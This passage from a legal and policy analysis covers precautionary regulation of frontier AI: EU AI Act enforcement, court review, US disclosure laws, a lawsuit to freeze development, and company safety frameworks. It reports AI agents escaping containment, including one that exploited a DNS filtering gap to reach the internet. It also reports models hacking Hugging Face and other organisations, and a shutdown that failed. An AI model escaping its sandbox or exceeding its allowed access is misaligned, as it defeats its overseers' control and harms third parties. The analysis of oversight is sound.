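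Article 55 gives the developer four duties:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

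The second duty covers "possible" risks, so a developer has to do the assessment even if nobody has yet shown that the danger is real. But unlike EU law on medicines and pesticides, the Act does not require approval before release. The developer whose biology tests gave mixed results may release its model once it believes it has met its duties. If the Commission disagrees, it has to make a case for intervening.

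Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that regulation should be based on risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not, partly because they leave little room for weighing risks against benefits. The threshold for training compute is also an imperfect guide to risk, because officials can check it easily but it does not show whether a model could help a novice obtain a pathogen. Exceeding it is a reasonable trigger for testing a model, but would be a poor reason for restricting the model without further evidence.

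### How much evidence the Commission needs

The Commission can ask a developer for documents. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), the AI Office may then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

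*Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission request that a developer take steps to comply with certain other duties, add safeguards against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act describes the evidence differently at each step.

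| Step | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| The Act's scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| The AI Office evaluates the model | Too little information on compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| The Commission requests safeguards | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", and the request is "necessary and appropriate" |
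| The Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |

The wording for safeguards is close to the test in *Pfizer*, where the judges required scientific support for a risk but not proof. A "substantiated concern" requires more than conjecture but less than a finding that the danger exists. The procedure is stricter than in *Pfizer*, however, because the concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92. If an outside laboratory published alarming results about a model, the Commission could use them as a reason to evaluate the model, but it could not request safeguards against a systemic risk based on the publication alone.

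As worded, Article 93 sets the fewest conditions on the most severe measures. Read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model without the evaluation it must complete before requesting a better misuse classifier. A practical argument for this reading is that the Commission would need to act before a full evaluation if a developer refused access to its model or the model was already causing damage.

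But a court would be unlikely to let the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to request a classifier. The Commission would have to show that a recall was necessary by explaining why safeguards would not be enough, and it could hardly do that without knowing what the model can do. The rule against acting on hypothetical risk would also apply. The Act's recital on these powers, reproduced by Springlex (2024), mentions safeguards "in the case of identified systemic risks" and then adds restriction, withdrawal and recall. It does not settle whether a risk must also be identified before a recall.

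The Commission can also take a less confrontational approach and first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This approach works well when test results are mixed, because the developer could promise a stronger classifier and a larger trial without either side having to prove its view of the danger.

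### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, left these powers in place. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Articles 92 or 93. The package did postpone rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains.

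The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty developers received them and that the questions covered safety and copyright. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The known steps so far are questions and warnings, and no court has had to interpret Article 93.

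The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

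It is also unclear how far the powers reach. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They have reason for doubt partly because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. A recital excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided the company does not need them to serve customers and their use does not affect people's rights. A developer that only uses a model internally might therefore escape some of the rules, even though internal use can be dangerous.

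### Precaution and proportionality in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet Article 55 by following the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused and has to demonstrate compliance another way. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

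The chapter's opening recitals name both principles. Under proportionality, the depth of an assessment and the detail of its paperwork should match the risk, and a developer need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. The precautionary principle covers risks for which the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Its only stated consequence is that developers should consider where trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks, not that they should withhold a model whenever the data are poor.

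A recital on managing risk throughout a model's life sets a more demanding rule. Developers will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk with less advanced ones. Another recital moderates this rule by favouring precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risk without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities.

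The developer applies these ideas when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must base the code's measurable risk tiers at least partly on what the model can do. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

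The developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that understated the model's abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around.

Suppose the developer with the mixed biology tests sets a tier for models that double novices' success. Its best estimate is that its model raises their success by a factor of 1.4. It thinks that better elicitation would raise this factor by a third, to about 1.9, and that new tools would add another 20% over the next year, bringing it to about 2.2. The developer should therefore treat the model as having reached the tier, even though the measured effect is well below it.

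When a model reaches the tier, the developer must add the safeguards it has linked to that tier and reassess the risk, allowing for the chance that the safeguards fail. It may still proceed, but only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must first make the risk acceptable, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so it applies even before the developer releases the model.

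The code thus makes doubt a reason for more protection without requiring proof of safety. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the tiers, the margin and the meaning of "acceptable". A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could set its tier at a tripling of success, which would put the same model below it. The company would have to justify that choice and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The protection therefore depends on whether the AI Office has the staff to read these justifications critically and the confidence to reject them.

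### How much testing a regulator may demand

Proportionality applies to tests as well as restrictions, since a large trial can take a developer months. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that regulators have no method for deciding how much evaluation the law can justify. Without one, regulators may require too little testing to protect the public, or so much that developers are burdened needlessly. The paper proposes that scientists develop ways to build proportionality into evaluation practice, so that it no longer depends mainly on an official's judgment.

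The paper applies the usual proportionality questions of suitability, necessity and balance to evaluations. Its test for balance requires only that the burden not "clearly outweigh" the benefit, which would leave regulators a good deal of discretion.

One way to quantify this is to ask whether a trial's result could change a decision. In the earlier invented example, a regulator could justify a $40 million delay for a trial if the company had no classifier, but would struggle to if it had one.

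Because this method calculates a test's value from known decisions, it leaves out the value of revealing a danger nobody had thought of, which matters for precaution. If regulators required only tests with a calculable benefit, they would look mainly for dangers they already understood. A sensible regulator would reserve some of the testing burden for open-ended exploration and keep its cost low.

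### How an EU court would review an order

Suppose the Commission evaluates the model, finds the mixed biology results worrying and requests that the developer withdraw it. Because a fine can follow, judges would probably treat the request as a decision the developer can challenge. The developer would have about two months to bring a case before the General Court, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

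The developer might first look for procedural mistakes. The AI Act gives it the same rights as the EU's general law on product checks, under which a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the Commission could act first and hear the company afterwards.

The Commission must also give reasons for its order, explaining which abilities concern it, what evidence supports that concern, and why a classifier or vetted access would not be enough. It could leave dangerous test details out of the published version, but it must tell the developer enough to defend itself and the judges enough to follow the argument. An order that mentioned only "unacceptable biological risk" could be annulled even if the model was dangerous.

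The judges would review the science for manifest error, without deciding for themselves whether the written exam or the laboratory experiment deserved more weight. The Court of Justice showed that this restraint has limits in an August 2025 judgment on titanium dioxide, a white pigment (joined cases C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P).

The Commission had classified some powders of the pigment as suspected of causing cancer when people inhale them. It relied on an opinion by a committee of the European Chemicals Agency, and the committee relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing the dust. Such a study is informative only if the rats' lungs were not so full of dust that the overload itself could explain the tumours. To calculate how full they were, the committee used the density of single particles. But the particles form clumps, which are less dense and take up more space,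 so the lungs may have been fuller than the committee calculated.

The General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals by France and the Commission. Judges may not replace the scientists' assessment with their own, but they can check whether the scientists considered all the relevant factors. The committee had not done so when it judged the study's reliability.

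A court could overturn an order against an AI model because of the same kind of omission. If evaluators concluded that a model greatly helps novices, but tested it without the classifier that customers can't switch off, they would have left out a factor that clearly matters for the hosted service. The developer could point this out without having to prove the model safe. An expert who weighed the same evidence differently would help the developer much less.

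The comparison has an important limit, because an authority classifying a chemical must meet set criteria for showing that the substance can cause cancer, while a provisional precaution requires only a well-supported suspicion. Judges might therefore accept a gap in the Commission's evidence on a new model more easily, provided that the Commission admitted the gap and explained why the remaining evidence was enough. They would be less likely to excuse the Commission for ignoring a known flaw.

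If the Commission also fined the developer, the judges could cancel, reduce or increase the fine instead of only checking it for obvious mistakes.

### Suspending an order while the case runs

An order stays in force while the developer challenges it, unless the president of the court suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the developer must show that it has a serious argument, that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and that its interest in suspension outweighs the interest in keeping the order.

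Irreparable harm is usually the hardest to show. Judges rarely count lost money as irreparable, because a court could award damages later. They make exceptions when the loss threatens the company's survival or when the company would permanently lose a large share of its market. A large developer with customers around the world would struggle to show that its survival was at risk, though it might argue that European customers who switched to a rival's model would never come back. Pfizer failed to get the ban on virginiamycin suspended in 1999, even though it was the only producer.

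The form of release would matter for the third condition. If the president suspended an order against a hosted model and the Commission later won, the developer could still switch the model off. But if the suspension let a developer publish open weights, the final judgment would come too late to protect anyone. A court could therefore reasonably suspend an order against a hosted model but refuse to suspend one against open weights, even with the same test results.

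For AI models, this early decision may settle the dispute. Pfizer waited almost four years for a judgment on its ban. Even an expedited case would take months, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The president has to decide quickly after a limited review of the evidence, so an authority has a considerable advantage if its file is clear and complete on the day of the order.

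### American disclosure laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

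California's SB 53 lets a developer release a model without showing that it is safe or getting official approval. But the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. California thus enforces whatever burden of proof the company chose, so a company that promised safeguards unless it could rule out a danger has much more to comply with than one that promised them only after proof of danger. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although even a weak framework is public and critics can compare it with others.

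New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's disclosure law, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The original ban would have required a court to decide how much risk is reasonable, a question disclosure laws leave to the developer and its critics.

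The federal government has mainly sought voluntary promises. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks, but it has no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. As Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would place the burden of proof differently:

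- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Inconclusive tests would probably count against release, because the developer would have to persuade the regulator.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government would have to show why a particular model is dangerous, without a fixed standard to measure it against.
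- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Officials would have better evidence of their own, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

Requiring approval before release protects best against irreversible mistakes, such as publishing dangerous weights, but it also lets the regulator delay every advanced model by working slowly. Giving the regulator only the power to block releases burdens developers less, but it protects people only if officials learn of the danger before the release. A law could combine the two by requiring approval for open weights and relying on the blocking power for hosted models.

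### The San Francisco suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on that day. They also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. No American regulator can yet impose these restrictions.

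The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Among the practices the groups call unlawful is deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

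Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites as evidence both past incidents and statements by the companies' leaders. The incidents include the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took days to notice. Other agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Amodei, one of the leaders cited, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

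The incidents would easily satisfy the EU's rule against relying on hypothetical risk, because they actually happened. They support restrictions on agents that can reach the internet, but they are weaker evidence for the much larger danger of human extinction. For that danger, the groups depend more on expert warnings and on executives' estimates, which are opinions rather than measurements. Still, the companies can hardly dismiss the danger as fanciful after describing it to the public and to investors.

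To obtain an order, the groups must first show that they have standing to sue, which under this California statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

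They must then show that the practices are unlawful or unfair and are likely to continue. If they ask for an order before trial, the judge will weigh their chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. The judge could also decline to act if the order would amount to doing a regulator's job, and freezing five companies' most advanced research would come close to that.

The breadth of the order is its greatest weakness under a proportionality test. Whatever the test results, it would stop a model that is better at translation or medical research as well as one that is better at hacking. The groups answer that a narrower order would not work because the companies have no reliable way to control any of these systems. They don't have enough evidence to show this for every kind of model. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*,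 finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction much harder to make. He points out that companies may not fully understand a system and still be able to control it.

The judge would also need a way to enforce the freeze. Someone would have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one when it improves on some tasks and gets worse on others, and leading models already score near the maximum on many of the tests that could settle this. A limit on training computation would be easier to check, but developers can improve a model without using more computation to train it.

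Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Eight states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida's order would let development continue under supervision, so it is easier to defend as proportionate. The eight states' condition is closer to a ban because no developer can currently meet it.

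By 13 November, no defendant in the San Francisco case had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. A separate lawsuit makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. If that theory succeeded, companies would need a law or a regulator's order to agree on a slowdown without legal risk.

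## Revising a restriction as evidence arrives

A precautionary restriction is provisional because the authority adopted it before it had enough evidence. EU food law and world trade law allow such restrictions but require authorities to review them.

Under Article 7(2) of the General Food Law, authorities must review a precautionary measure "within a reasonable period of time". The period depends on the risk and on the kind of scientific information needed to resolve the uncertainty. The Commission's guidelines on precaution also tie a measure's duration to scientific progress and set no expiry date. An authority can keep a measure for years if the research takes that long, but the measure is hard to defend if nobody is researching the risk.

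The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers trade restrictions meant to keep out pests, diseases and unsafe food, is clearer about who must gather the evidence. Under Article 5.7, the government that adopts a provisional measure must itself seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case over this in 1999, after requiring exporters to test their codling moth treatments separately on each variety of fruit. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence that the varieties differed, and that almost four years was too long to go without reviewing the requirement when such evidence would have been fairly easy to collect.

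An authority can have companies gather some of the evidence. The regulation that banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic feed additive, required the European Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, partly using resistance monitoring by the companies that sold such additives. With AI models, the developer will usually have to run the tests, because only it has the model without safeguards. But the developer also benefits if the results lead the authority to lift the restriction, so outsiders need to check them.

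### Artegodan and a change of expert opinion

Sometimes experts change their minds although the data stay the same, as they did with a group of amphetamine-like appetite suppressants. In 1996 the Commission, on the advice of the EU's committee on medicines, let the drugs stay on the market under tighter conditions. By 1999 the committee had decided that a drug for obesity must keep weight off in the long term, and nobody had shown that these drugs did. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the authorisations. Artegodan, a German company that sold one of the drugs, challenged the order along with other manufacturers.

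The Court of First Instance annulled the order in November 2002 (T-74/00 and joined cases) for two separate reasons. The first was lack of competence, because EU law at the time left the withdrawal of these authorisations to the national authorities that had granted them.

The judges' second reason was that even if the Commission had had the power, it had not met the conditions for using it. An authority can withdraw a medicine without resolving the scientific uncertainty, but it needs "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about the medicine's safety or efficacy. The committee had used the same data on efficacy in 1996 and 1999. A new consensus about how to judge obesity drugs could justify withdrawal only if new data or information supported it.

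The Commission appealed, and in July 2003 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal (C-39/03 P), agreeing that the Commission lacked competence. That was enough to decide the case, so the Court did not examine the reasoning on evidence, which therefore has only the authority of a lower court.

That reasoning is still attractive because it stops an authority from reversing itself whenever a committee's membership changes. But a new standard can be better than the old one even if nobody has run another trial. Doctors may have realised that a few months of weight loss are not worth the risk.

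For AI models, the requirement of new data would often be easy to meet. Suppose a regulator accepted a model despite its high score on a virology exam, and a laboratory trial of other models later showed that such scores predict how much practical help a model gives better than anyone had thought. The regulator would then have new data about the model without retesting it. Increased worry among its advisers would not count as new data, and neither should reduced worry among a company's staff when the company wants to relax a safeguard.

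### What a review clause should contain

Suppose the developer with the mixed biology results releases its model with a classifier that blocks most virology questions, and promises to review the block. The developer should write down four things before it sees any new results, so that the promise can be checked.

A restriction that may be revised needs a question narrow enough to answer, a test and a review date. A trial can show whether the model at least doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory workflow, but the broader question of whether the model is safe will never be settled. The trial could have 300 novices in each group, with outside specialists checking the raw results. The review could take place six months after release, or earlier if someone finds a universal jailbreak or the developer retrains the model.

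Last, the developer has to say which results would change the restriction. In this invented example, the developer lifts the block only if the whole 95% interval is below a doubling, and tightens the block if the best estimate is above a doubling.

| Novices who finish with AI, and without it (300 in each group) | Ratio (approximate 95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 1.0 (0.55 to 1.8) | Lift the block |
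| 30 and 20 | 1.5 (0.87 to 2.6) | Keep the block and set a new date |
| 44 and 20 | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.6) | Limit virology help to vetted users |

The rule deliberately treats tightening and loosening the restriction differently. If the developer waited to tighten until the whole interval was above 2, about 70 novices with AI would have to finish for every 20 without it.

The clause should also cover what happens if the date passes without results. If the restriction then lapses, the developer gains by postponing the trial. If it continues, a regulator that runs the trial itself can keep the restriction by doing nothing. A sensible default depends on whether lifting the restriction can be undone. Withheld weights should stay withheld because they can't be recalled once released, while an expensive restriction on a hosted model could lapse because the company can restore it.

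In 2026, OpenAI revised one precaution in less than four weeks as its concern about a model grew. On 7 August, it determined that the model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after more evaluations, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

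### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a research question in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

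A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described the company's rule for this situation, a rule-out standard for running experiments. Staff should pause a run if they could not "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the 20 September alert was top priority, the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

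The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them internally with tools. The pause did not concern a public release. OpenAI separately delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI wanted to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

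OpenAI said it would resume only after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model involved. It specified the problem and a kind of test, but not what result would count as passing. Its other public statement, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", left that to its own judgment. The missing date matters less here because OpenAI itself bore the burden of the pause, so the danger was that it would resume too early.

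OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause, and announced this on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access for frontier training and begun a campaign to find other ways a model could escape. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

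Those findings don't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since a good search for weaknesses should find some, and training without internet access is safer than relying on a filter. But outsiders learned of the restart three weeks late, and OpenAI had published no standard for judging it.

The safeguards that remain are narrower than the pause and address what went wrong. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now runs offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, also argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) continues. It calls full safety cases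 (rigorous arguments about risk like those in aviation) an "aspirational north star".

Replacing a total stop with lasting, targeted controls would be the proportionate choice, provided that the controls work. They also take resources to run, and in August OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

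OpenAI's older contracts with external evaluators gave outsiders little means to check its decisions about restrictions. The excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

Each company has since let evaluators work inside it. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff, whom it compared to resident bank examiners. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described assessments by four organisations. Two of the four published details of their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat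 Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the terms for METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
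| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected evaluations, for six weeks | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

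In September, Sam Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

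METR had already seen some of Anthropic's internal material before this arrangement. Its review of the February risk report reused evidence from its earlier review of the company's sabotage report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that evidence included a version of the sabotage report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR probably now has enough access to check whether Anthropic's stated reasons match its internal evidence.

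Transluce is not allowed to publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, so it could not tell the public about a model like the one that escaped in September. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question management. METR's work on the largest training run is closer to what outsiders would need. The most useful new right may be that Apollo Research and Transluce can state publicly what OpenAI refused them and how this affected their conclusions, which helps readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

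Neither company needs an evaluator's agreement to lift a restriction. Transluce's access was due to start in early December, two months after OpenAI resumed training. The evaluators can therefore check parts of a company's reasoning, but mostly after the company has acted on it.

### Restrictions that outlast their reason

France's ban on British beef is an example of a restriction that stayed too long. The EU allowed exports to resume from August 1999 under strict conditions, but France kept its ban because its food safety agency still had doubts. The EU's scientific steering committee examined those doubts and unanimously found that they did not justify the ban. The Court of Justice ruled against France in December 2001, and France lifted the ban in October 2002.

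A restriction that lasts a long time can still be justified. The EU never lifted its "interim" ban on virginiamycin. Concern about antibiotic resistance persisted, and in 2006 the EU stopped farmers from using any antibiotics to promote growth.

AI has few clear examples of restrictions that outlasted the reasons for them, perhaps because companies want to sell their models and replace them within months. The closest is GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full version for more than two months after two graduates had published a close copy. Anthropic kept Claude Fable 5's overly broad biology blocks for about two months, and argued that the broad version had let it release the model sooner.

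A company can reduce this problem by reviewing a restriction piece by piece. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused many kinds of research, then decided separately whether each could safely resume. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first. A single decision about the whole pause would have either delayed harmless work until the riskiest work was safe to resume or let the riskiest work restart too early.

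### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

The opposite failure is to relax a rule just as it is about to apply. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and later that month it replaced the threshold.

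OpenAI is also revising its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI announced the revision on 18 August 2026, soon after finding that Astra might be at that level, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI responds that most of its framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic maintains that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

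OpenAI's answer is fairly convincing. Its models had escaped during internal testing, which is new evidence that it needed stronger training rules. It also classified Astra as Critical under the old framework before replacing it, so the revision did not exempt Astra from the stricter treatment. Whether the new framework is weaker will depend on its text.

The reasoning in *Artegodan* suggests a way to tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or evading it. The company should be able to point to new data showing that the old threshold measured the wrong thing. It should also use the old wording to assess any model already near the threshold, publish the result, and apply the new wording only to later models. Anthropic partly did this in February 2026, when it made its finding on Claude Opus 4.6 before changing the threshold. It did not do so in May 2025, when it narrowed its security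 standard and applied the change immediately to the model it was about to release.
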